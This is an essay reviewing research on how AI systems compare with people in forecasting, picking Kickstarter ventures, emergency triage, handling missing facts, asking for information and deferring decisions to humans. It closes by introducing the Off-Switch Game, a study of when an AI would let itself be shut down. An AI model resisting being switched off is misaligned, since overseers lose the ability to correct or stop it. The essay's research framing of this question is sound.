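The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means, for instance, that one team gave the right answer 61% and the other gave it 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the results for every season:

| Season | Professionals' lead per question | Statistically significant? |
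|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

A lead of 0.26 points is like assigning the right answer a probability of 50.1% instead of 50%. The summer result is a statistical tie, but Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. But a lead like the one in spring 2025 would be very hard to reconcile with this result.

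The best people may still be slightly better than the best individual bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the right bots also matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots did 12 points worse than the professionals, while the ten best bots almost matched them.

Bots have also reached the top of the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. The contest has new topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a season has about fifty questions, and that people came first and second in spring 2026, with an AI system third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer season and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a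 year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. AI systems finished first and second in September, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026), and no AI had won the Cup before.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest between teams, because winning against hundreds of entrants on only fifty questions takes some luck, and many entrants barely take part. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551 in summer 2025, but it was also 37th among the 51 entrants that had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

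A separate test supports the same conclusion but has attracted more criticism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions are about sports results, temperature records and the like, not what decision-makers need to know. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. Another critique, *The copier line*, finds that when forecasters could see the current price on a prediction market, which is itself a forecast, 442 of 527 did worse than that price and none clearly beat it, so a system could score well on those questions by copying the price.

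Even so, the contests are weak evidence that people have a special advantage when nobody has the facts. Skilled professionals had a clear lead in spring 2025, but a year later that lead had almost disappeared. Most doctors, judges and officials have far less practice at forecasting than these professionals.

### Reasoning ahead of the data

Questions in forecasting contests usually concern a near future much like the present. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This works well on average, but in 1903 it would have led forecasters to underestimate aeroplanes.

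Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, use this to argue for human judgement. They say AI systems learn from past data and so fit their beliefs to existing evidence. People can instead start with a theory that the evidence doesn't yet support, work out what would have to be true, and run experiments to produce the missing evidence. Felin and Holweg call this gap between belief and evidence a data–belief asymmetry, and think new knowledge depends on it.

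Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb were just as dismissive. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896, and another attempt failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded. The *New York Times* suggested that human flight might take one to ten million years.

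The Wrights tried to find out why earlier attempts at flight had failed. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, but the Wrights studied how birds hold their wings in a turn. They built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes and found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. They used their theory to decide what data to look for, and much of it didn't exist until they ran their experiments.

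This is a good account of how discoveries happen, but a weaker argument for trusting people over algorithms. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked an example where the unlikely belief turned out to be right, and that it's hard to tell in advance which beliefs are ahead of their time and which are delusions. The example shows that a few people were right when most experts were wrong, but this only helps a decision-maker who can tell which few to trust. LeConte, Kelvin and Newcomb were also using human judgement when they got flight wrong, and a Delphi panel of eminent scientists in 1900 might well have agreed with them that it was impossible.

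The Wright brothers are also a doubtful example of people who were right to ignore the evidence. They rejected a bad inference from the weight of birds and then collected better evidence than anyone else had. Felin and Holweg themselves say the brothers grew more confident as they learned how flight worked.

An idea can be worth testing even if you don't believe it will work. Suppose a wind tunnel costs $1,000 and a working aeroplane would be worth $1 million. Even with a 1% chance of success, the experiment is worth $10,000 on average. A cautious forecaster could therefore expect the Wrights to fail and still pay for their wind tunnel. Felin and Holweg could reply that progress needs people who believe more than the evidence justifies, because hardly anyone would risk their life on a 1% chance. That may be true, but it concerns what motivates people, not who predicts better.

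*Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a 2025 column that Felin co-wrote for Communications of the ACM, applies the argument to business. The founders of Airbnb believed that strangers would stay in each other's homes, while investors and hotel experts thought they wouldn't. The founders produced evidence for their belief by building a way to match guests with hosts and help them trust each other.

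Later results have undermined the claims about AI in both works. Felin and Holweg wrote that a language model can't reason or solve new problems, and the column cited AI's poor results on unfamiliar puzzles. AI systems have since solved important open problems in mathematics, which is one reason de Neufville gives for changing his mind about their forecasting. They have also learned the rules of unfamiliar games and finished them in fewer moves than most people. Neither achievement required building and testing anything in the physical world, so part of the argument still holds, but they show that training on past data doesn't limit a model to repeating it.

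### A contest to pick successful ventures

New products are a good test of the argument because each one is a bet on something that hasn't happened yet. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and AI systems to predict how much money 30 American technology projects would raise on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for products in advance. All the projects started after the models' training data ended, and they collected all the predictions before fundraising closed.

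The language models, managers and investors all judged the projects from the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name and the amount raised so far. Nineteen language models each compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model, and the researchers ranked the projects by how often a model picked them. They built another ranking from the answers of 346 managers, who made three comparisons each. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without computers or other help.

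| Who made the ranking | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's lowered the correlation to 0.67. This fits the earlier finding that people tend to reduce accuracy when the AI is better than they are.

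The models clearly beat the managers, but their lead over the best investor is less certain. The gap between Gemini and that investor narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, while the investor was the best of only three people, so the models had more chances to produce a high score by luck. Csaszar and colleagues sometimes put the best human's accuracy at about 60%, and the university's summary, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), repeats this as three in five, but the detailed results give 67%. In that summary, Csaszar also points out that business strategy has no equivalent of Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to a computer in 1997. The three investors were current students or recent graduates, so they can't stand in for the world's best.

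To test whether AI can spot the rare big success as well as judge ordinary projects, the researchers added up the money raised by each forecaster's top five picks and compared it with the total for the five projects that raised the most. Eleven of the models and the managers' pooled ranking got more than 83% of that total, while all the other forecasters, including all three investors, got 50% or less. But just two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, had raised 78% of the money. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which forecasters picked those two, and 30 projects are too few to show that AI is generally good at finding outliers.

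Defenders of Felin and Holweg can reply that predicting whether a venture will succeed is different from conceiving it. Here, people had already conceived every product on the list. Csaszar and colleagues largely accept this distinction. They say their results favour AI only for evaluating ideas, and that the models may have benefited from short, standardised summaries and quick, public outcomes.

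The reply is correct, but it supports only a narrower claim. The founders of all 30 projects presumably believed in their ideas before there was much evidence for them. Only 11 reached their fundraising goals, and six raised less than $100. The founders couldn't tell whether a theory was true just by having one, and someone who could fund only five projects would have done better to follow Gemini than any of the three investors.

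Raising money on Kickstarter also doesn't show that a venture will succeed, since one of the funded ventures might never deliver its product and one of the unfunded ones might become the next Airbnb. The summaries also left out what the founders knew privately, such as how customers had reacted to an early version. To test whether people are better than AI systems at conceiving ventures, researchers would have to let both propose products, give them the same budget for experiments, and see whose products people still wanted several years later.

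## How language models handle a case with facts missing

In the Kickstarter contest, the language models worked from tidy summaries of about 500 words. Patients arrive at an emergency department without such a summary, and two studies from 2026 that tested language models on emergency cases seem to contradict each other. In one, a model was better than doctors at diagnosis, and its lead was apparently largest when it had the least information. In the other, six models judged how urgently patients needed care and did far worse than clinicians.

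### Finished notes and unfolding conversations

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior doctors, using the records of 76 randomly chosen patients whom a Boston hospital had admitted through its emergency department. The model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages: after a nurse's first assessment (triage), after an emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors marked the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

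| | Triage | Emergency doctor's examination | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

The o1 model's lead over Physician 1 was largest at triage, when information was scarcest, and had almost disappeared by admission. But its lead over Physician 2 was largest at the second stage. At triage, o1 was right about 9 more patients than Physician 1 and 13 more than Physician 2.

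An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), lists the contents of the triage notes as the patient's age, sex, vital signs and main complaint, along with the nurse's own note, a presumptive diagnosis and an urgency rating. A nurse had therefore already decided what to ask, picked out what mattered and suggested a diagnosis. The two doctors worked from the same notes without seeing the patient, so unlike the intensive-care doctors who did better than risk scores, they had no information about the patient that the model lacked.

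Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. A triage nurse mainly has to spot the people who can't wait. In a separate test on 18 written cases, a preview version of o1 typically listed 92% of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but it did not do significantly better than doctors or the older GPT-4.

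Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested urgency ratings directly. Many American hospitals rate patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The researchers took 425 hospital records with known ratings and used AI to turn each one into a conversation between a nurse and a patient. Six models rated the patients from the finished records, and also from the conversations at five points, starting with the opening exchange about the main complaint. The score was

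agreement = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error if the same ratings were shuffled among the patients)

A perfect rater scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Because the errors are squared, rating a level 1 patient as level 3 counts four times as much as rating them as level 2. A rater who was off by one level on every patient would score about 0.7.

In a further test on 50 of the conversations, the models and three clinicians could choose at each point to give a rating or wait to read more.

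| | Finished record | Opening exchange | Whole conversation | Free to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Three clinicians | – | – | – | 0.89–0.94 |

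The first column largely reconciles the two studies. The models did reasonably well with finished records, the kind of material o1 had, and much worse with conversations about the same patients. Missing facts can't fully explain this gap, because the models did no better at the end of the conversation than at the beginning.

The models could pick out relevant facts but didn't use them well. Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 danger signs per conversation with the most urgent patients and 1.8 with the least urgent. But in the four Gemma and Qwen models, where the researchers could see the probability given to each rating, the typical probability of the correct rating fell as the conversation went on, by about half in one model and by more than 80% in another.

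Srirag and colleagues describe this as anchoring on the patient's main complaint. Deleting the opening exchange lowered the models' early scores, while deleting later parts made almost no difference. Moving the opening exchange to the end hardly changed the final scores, so the models relied on the complaint wherever it came, and the order of the facts doesn't seem to be the problem. Giving a rating too early seems to be at most part of the problem. The clinicians waited longer before giving one, but no model scored above 0.46 even when it had to read these conversations in full.

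The size of the gap between the models and the clinicians is in doubt. The clinicians were co-authors with between three months and two years of experience in emergency departments. Their near-perfect agreement with the hospital's ratings is surprising, because real triage nurses make mistakes. The AI-written conversations may have contained clearer clues than real ones do. Two emergency clinicians wrote 50 other conversations, on which the models scored between 0.48 and 0.63 by the end, but a sample that small gives only rough figures.

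The models are also out of date. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse than the newer Claude Fable 5.2 on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a player also has to gather information step by step. A newer model might do much better in a conversation too.

All six models tended to rate the most urgent patients as less urgent than they were, an error that would be dangerous in a hospital. Their ratings also agreed with each other more than with the correct ratings, so taking a vote among the models would not have fixed this.

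Nobody in either study could ask the patient a question. The clinicians could wait for the next answer, but somebody else had already chosen the questions. In a real case, a doctor has to notice that a fact is missing, work out how much doubt that leaves and decide whether the fact is worth asking about. Other researchers have tested language models on each of these steps.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

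Some missing facts don't change the answer. Doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A score of two or more means high risk. A 65-year-old man who has already had a stroke is therefore at high risk whatever else is in his history. If another man of 65 has an unknown history, his score could be anything from 0 to 5, so the right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the available facts don't settle the matter.

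For any such score, let Sₘᵢₙ and Sₘₐₓ be the lowest and highest totals that the missing facts allow, and let T be the threshold. The matter is open only if

Sₘᵢₙ < T ≤ Sₘₐₓ

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models handle missing facts when applying 16 medical scores: OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-pro and GPT-5.2, DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro. It tested each model only on the scores whose rules the model could explain correctly. When the models reasoned step by step, they almost never made a mistake if they had all the facts. If facts were missing but made no difference to the verdict, they were right about 90% of the time. If the missing facts did matter, they abstained only about 55% of the time and otherwise gave a verdict.

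Of the 125 wrong answers, 102 (81.6%) came from imputation, or filling in a missing fact with a guessed value. Most often, the models treated an unmentioned finding as absent. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro had four of the eight facts needed for a pancreatitis score, and all four were reassuring. It calculated that the illness would count as severe only if at least three of the other four were abnormal, and answered that it wasn't severe.

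That may well be right as a prediction, but it counts as an error because the question was whether the patient met the criteria, and the facts didn't settle that. The missing facts were all blood test results. A doctor who reads "not severe" may not order the tests, while one who reads "unable to determine" probably will.

Some models also abstained when the facts given were enough for an answer. GPT-5.2 abstained on whether a newborn's Apgar score was normal because the description left out the baby's muscle tone. The other four items already added up to 7, which is enough to count as normal.

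Warning the models that mistakes would have terrible consequences made them abstain more, but not always in the right cases. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 73% to 86% on the cases it couldn't settle but fell from 81% to 62% on those it could. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 50% to 67% on the cases it couldn't settle and still got all the others right. Because of the Gemini result, Watanabe and colleagues' findings don't quite support their conclusion that fewer rash answers inevitably mean more needless abstention.

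The researchers didn't test any people, but assumed that doctors would score 100% because the task requires only logic. Clinicians sometimes give different answers when they see the same file twice, though, so a busy doctor might well make mistakes too.

Training can teach models to notice gaps of a particular kind. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, worked with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. In one task, the model estimates the chance that a student will drop out and decides whether to offer support. Support is worth offering if that chance is at least

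cost of needless support / (cost of needless support + cost of a missed dropout)

If needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, support should be offered when the probability of dropout is above 9.1%. The researchers then replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. For these cases, they trained the models to give their probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide.

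The models learned to do this, but they then became worse at making decisions when nothing was missing. Five of the six did best as a pair of specially trained versions, one to check that the case was complete and one to make the decision. The missing fact was always one of the same two costs, so spotting it was much easier than noticing anything a patient might have left out. But such costs are often missing in real life. The doctor can't use the formula for the man with chest pain until he tells her how much he would mind a needless night in hospital.

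### Showing how much doubt is left

Imputation can be a sound method. Statisticians often fill in a missing value many times with different plausible guesses and repeat their analysis for each one. If the results vary a lot, the missing value matters. Gemini's mistake with the pancreatitis score was to use only one guess.

A language model can also answer the same question many times, and van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested whether its answers vary more when it has less to go on. He put 400 questions to GPT-4o-mini, ten times each, with the whole passage that contained the answer, with shorter and shorter parts of it, and finally without it. He then measured the spread of the answers in two ways. Confidence was the share of the ten answers that went to the most common one. Entropy was

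H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of each different answer. Suppose five of the ten answers are "Paris" and the other five are "Rome". Confidence is 50% and entropy is 0.69. If the other five are all different cities, confidence is still 50%, but entropy rises to 1.50.

Confidence was a poor warning sign. On 148 questions for which the model needed the passage, its accuracy without it was only 5%, but its most common answer still made up 52% of its answers on average. Entropy, by contrast, rose steadily as more of the passage was removed. This difference between the two measures partly reflects how van Buuren chose the questions, since one of his criteria was that the answers varied without the passage. Overall, entropy had a modest advantage, explaining at most 5.7 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy than confidence did.

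Neither measure helps when a model makes the same wrong guess every time, which happened with 41 of the 400 questions. One question asked what "AFC" stands for. The passage was about American football, so the right answer was "American Football Conference", but without the passage the model kept giving the name of the Asian football confederation. That's a sensible guess for anyone who doesn't know which sport the question is about, but the ten matching answers don't show that it is a guess.

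GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the method works with any model. A hospital could ask a model the same question ten times to see how much its answers vary, which a doctor who asks only once can't see.

### Asking for the facts that matter

A model that lacks a fact somebody else has can ask for it. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as arranging door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The model's records were incomplete or out of date, and a simulated colleague had the missing or updated facts, for example that vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, not 11:40. The colleague could send up to 15 messages. The model was told that its first plan would count, so it had good reason to ask before planning.

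To find out which facts were worth asking about, the researchers calculated how much a planner could lose by not knowing each one:

regret = the smallest value, over all possible plans, of max(loss if the fact is true, loss if it is false)

This resembles the value of looking at the sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella, but it uses the worse of the two cases instead of the average. Regret is zero if the same plan is best either way. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so there is no point in asking about the price. The researchers also paired many of the useful facts with a similar-sounding useless one. In the two-vehicle task, vehicle 2 also had to be back earlier than the records said, but this didn't affect the best plan.

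| | First plans that couldn't work | Useful facts learned | Similar-sounding useless facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans couldn't work, so most failures came from facts they hadn't found. GLM hardly asked anything. The others asked several questions per task but were only slightly better at finding useful facts than useless ones. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the useless ones. After up to two chances to revise a rejected plan, 42% to 58% of the models' plans still couldn't work.

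These models are more recent than those in the medical studies, so this is better evidence about current systems. But the tasks were harder than real life because the colleague answered only questions about a specific thing, such as a particular vehicle. The question "Is there anything else I should know?" got no useful reply, although a real dispatcher would probably have mentioned the 10:00 deadline.

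The study also doesn't show whether people would have asked better questions, because no person did the planning. Nineteen people took part, but only as the colleague, on 22 of the smaller tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated colleague. This is a problem for the idea that people should supply private information and let an algorithm combine it, because someone may know about the broken leg and not mention it unless the algorithm, or whoever runs it, asks the right question.

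### Choosing what to look at

Extra facts can also make a decision depend less on the wording of the question. People tend to prefer a safe option when it is described as saving 200 out of 600 lives, and to gamble when it is described as letting 400 people die, although the outcomes are the same. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports the same pattern in six older models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. With no further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording was about losses. When they could first read two cards with details of the options, this gap shrank in all six. With four cards, it ranged from 4 points for GPT-4.1 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini.

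But most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have just made the safe option look better. The researchers also gave the scenarios to 198 students. The gap was 19 points among those who read at most one card, with no clear gap in decisions made after reading more. However, the students chose how many cards to read, and they all answered the questions about gains before those about losses, which covered different topics. The cards may therefore have had no effect on the gap.

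*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that gives a cleaner comparison of how people and models choose what to look at. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then has to say which one is different.

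At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the odd one out. If the player presses button A and sees red, its chance rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 37.5%

If A shows green, its chance falls to about 6%. The best strategy is to always press the most likely button that isn't blocked, and to name the most likely one at the end. A program that does this wins 67.8% of games.

The researchers recruited 50 people, 46 of whom finished all 100 games. People won about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best language models, such as GPT-5 mini. To separate the effects of two kinds of mistake, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won by pressing the same buttons and then drawing the right conclusion. The difference between 67.8% and that figure is the loss from pressing the wrong buttons, and the difference between that figure and the player's actual win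 rate is the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion.

Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model lost more than people by pressing the wrong buttons. Letting the models reason for longer cut their losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but cut their losses from poor button choices by only 3.0. Part of the gap between people and models may come from the set-up, because the models played in text and could waste a turn by naming a blocked button, which the screen that people used didn't allow.

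If a person and a language model played this game as a team, it would make sense for the person to press the buttons and for one of the better models to name the odd one out. The work behind the Boston hospital's notes was divided in the same way, with a nurse asking the questions and o1 interpreting the answers. But a few lines of ordinary code would do both jobs in the game at least as well as a person or a model, because the odds are fixed and known, which is rarely true for a patient with chest pain.

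## When a system should hand a decision to a person

A hospital doesn't have to choose once and for all between a model and its doctors. It could let the model settle some cases and send the rest to a doctor, which researchers call deferral. To do that, it needs a rule for choosing which cases to send. The basic rule is to defer when

expected loss if the algorithm decides > expected loss if the person decides + cost of asking

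Expected loss is the average harm from mistakes in cases with the same recorded facts. Asking a person takes up their time, and the delay may cause harm. If every mistake counts as 1, the expected loss is the chance of a mistake.

### Why the algorithm's own doubt is not enough

An older rule depends only on the algorithm's chance of being right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace it to Chow's 1970 work on the reject option, which lets a system give no answer in exchange for a fixed penalty c. If the penalty for a mistake is 1, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. When c is 0.2, that chance must be at least 80%.

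This works well if handing a case to a person has about the same drawbacks each time, as when a sorting machine puts unreadable envelopes aside for a clerk. But a doctor who takes over a case can also be wrong, and more often about some patients than others.

Suppose an algorithm makes 350 mistakes in 1,000 cases where a certain fact is missing. If doctors have only the same incomplete files and would make 400 mistakes, handing them the cases adds 50. If they have private information that reduces their mistakes to 200, handing them the cases prevents 150. The algorithm is equally unsure in both situations, so we can't tell from its uncertainty whether deferring would help.

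Deferring to a doctor can also make sense when the algorithm is fairly sure. If the algorithm is wrong for 5% of a group of patients and doctors are wrong for 1%, deferring prevents an average of four mistakes per 100 patients. The hospital should defer unless asking doctors about those 100 patients does more harm than the four mistakes would.

The system can't see the doctor's private information when it decides whether to defer, but it may be able to tell whether she is likely to have any. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, doctors have examined 500 of the patients and know the other 500 only from a file. They are wrong about 20% of the first group and 40% of the second, so deferring every case leads to 300 mistakes. Deferring only the first group leads to 275, because the system makes 175 mistakes on the second group where doctors would make 200. Telling the system whether a doctor has examined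 each patient would therefore prevent 25 mistakes, even if that fact had nothing to do with the patient's health.

### Training a system to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the algorithm also learns from the decision-maker's record. In the paper's tests, this was more accurate than the reject option at the same rates of deferral, because the model adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses.

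Mozannar and Sontag's version works like this:

1. Collect past cases with the recorded facts, the true outcome and the answer the person gave.
2. Build a model that divides 100% between all the possible answers and one extra option, "defer".
3. For each past case, train the model to give a larger share to the correct answer. If the person was right, train it to give a larger share to "defer" as well.
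4. In a new case, defer if "defer" gets at least as large a share as any answer.

The quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − R × log(share of "defer")

where R is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to deferral exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Take a yes-or-no question on which the model's best answer is right 65% of the time. If the person is right 80% of the time, "defer" ends up with a share of 44% and the best answer with 36%, so the system defers. If the person is right only 60% of the time, "defer" gets 37.5% and the best answer 41%, so the system answers.

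A simpler method is to train one model to answer and another to predict when the person is right, then compare them. The drawback is that the answering model also learns to answer cases that the person would handle anyway. In one test, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of picture perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, the joint method was right about 70% of the time and the simpler one about 62%.

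A more realistic test simulated a typical person from real people's answers about 10,000 small pictures of things such as cats and horses. The simulated person was right 95.2% of the time. To build the system, the researchers used the person's answers for only 5,000 pictures. For another 50,000, they used a model's guesses about where the person would go wrong. The system answered 52% of the test cases itself and got 99.2% of those right. Including the cases it deferred to the person, accuracy was 96.3%. That is only about one percentage point better than the person alone, but the person had to answer only about half the cases.

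A hospital would find it harder to collect the data. It would need doctors' answers and the true outcomes for many patients, and earlier decisions often hide some of those outcomes, as they do in bail cases. The doctors would also have to give their answers under normal working conditions, because a system trained on their labels for old files would not learn how much they notice at the bedside. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) tries to reduce the amount of data needed by choosing the examples that reveal most about where a person makes mistakes.

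Even good records can go out of date. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis doesn't cover experts who change their behaviour or aren't available. Other recent work addresses these problems, including *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which deals with overloaded experts. Overload matters because the burden of asking an expert grows with every case in the queue. A doctor with one patient waiting might take a case that she should refuse with thirty waiting.

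Deferral can also make a system less fair than either the model or the person would be alone, so the combined system needs a separate fairness test. Mozannar and Sontag tested the simpler method on tweets that might contain hate speech or offensive language. The model wrongly flagged harmless tweets 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English, and a simulated human moderator did so 3 points more often. When the two shared the work, the gap was 45 points.

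### Asking for the fact, abstaining or combining judgements

When a fact is missing, a system can hand the decision to a person, get the fact and then answer, or abstain. The table compares these options for the algorithm that is wrong in 35% of incomplete cases, using invented penalties on a scale where a mistake counts as 1.

| What the system does | Chance of a mistake | Other costs | Expected loss |
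|---|---|---|---|
| Answers anyway | 35% | 0 | 0.35 |
| Abstains | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Defers to a doctor with private information | 20% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Gets the missing fact, then answers | 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Abstaining has a downside, because the patient still needs some kind of care while nobody has decided. Getting the fact is the best option here, but deferring would be better if the loss from getting it were more than 0.15, perhaps because it took a scan and several hours. Language models often don't generate questions about the facts that matter, so the hospital may have to build this comparison into the system.

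A hospital could also combine the two judgements in every case. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, do this with a short formula. For a choice between A and B, each member of the team gets a number whose size is their confidence and whose sign is positive for A and negative for B. The chance that A is right is then

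1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = b₀ + b₁ × person + b₂ × machine

The three values of b come from past cases, so a more reliable team member gets a larger weight. Suppose b₀ is 0, the person's weight is 1 and the machine's is 2. If the person chooses A with a confidence of 0.9 and the machine chooses B with a confidence of 0.3, s is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A then has a 57% chance of being right, so the team goes with the person's choice even though the person has the smaller weight.

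Yáñez and colleagues tested the formula on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, each containing a real abstract and a version with altered results. Neuroscientists and three language models from the Llama 2 family had to pick the real one. The models were more accurate, but adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models. This worked partly because people were right more often when they were more confident, with 82% correct when highly confident and 63% when not very confident. The abstracts that were difficult for people also differed from those that were difficult for the models. When the researchers left out the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

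Llama 2 is an old family of models, and the researchers deliberately avoided the best models and the test questions on which models had the biggest lead. They accept that a much better machine may gain nothing from a human partner. In the Kickstarter contest, adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's made it less accurate. With enough past cases, the formula could limit this loss of accuracy by giving the investor a weight close to zero, but the investor's time would then be wasted. Unlike deferral, combining judgements means asking a person in every case.

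If a person will make the final decision, designers can choose advice that adds to what that person already knows. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had 1,083 people each make 25 imaginary hiring decisions. The participants knew what job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants.

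The obvious design recommends the decision that is most often right for each personality type. An alternative excludes engineers when calculating which decision is most often right, because participants should know to hire engineers regardless of the advice.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People without advice | 69.5% |
| Algorithm alone | 76.0% |
| People with the obvious advice | 76.2% |
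| People with advice that leaves out the engineers | 81.6% |

People often rightly ignored the algorithm's advice about engineers, so the algorithm could focus on applicants they were unsure about. In another version, the algorithm gave no advice on two of the five personality types, and people were right 78.8% of the time. But the researchers knew exactly what information the people and the algorithm each had, and showed participants a chart of all the applicants. A hospital would first have to find out what its doctors know and when they ignore advice.

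### When the missing fact is what the person wants

An algorithm could calculate the exact risk that the man with chest pain faces and still lack information about how much he minds missing the wedding. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model this kind of gap in *The Off-Switch Game*, which examines when an AI system would let someone switch it off, even though that would stop it from completing its task.

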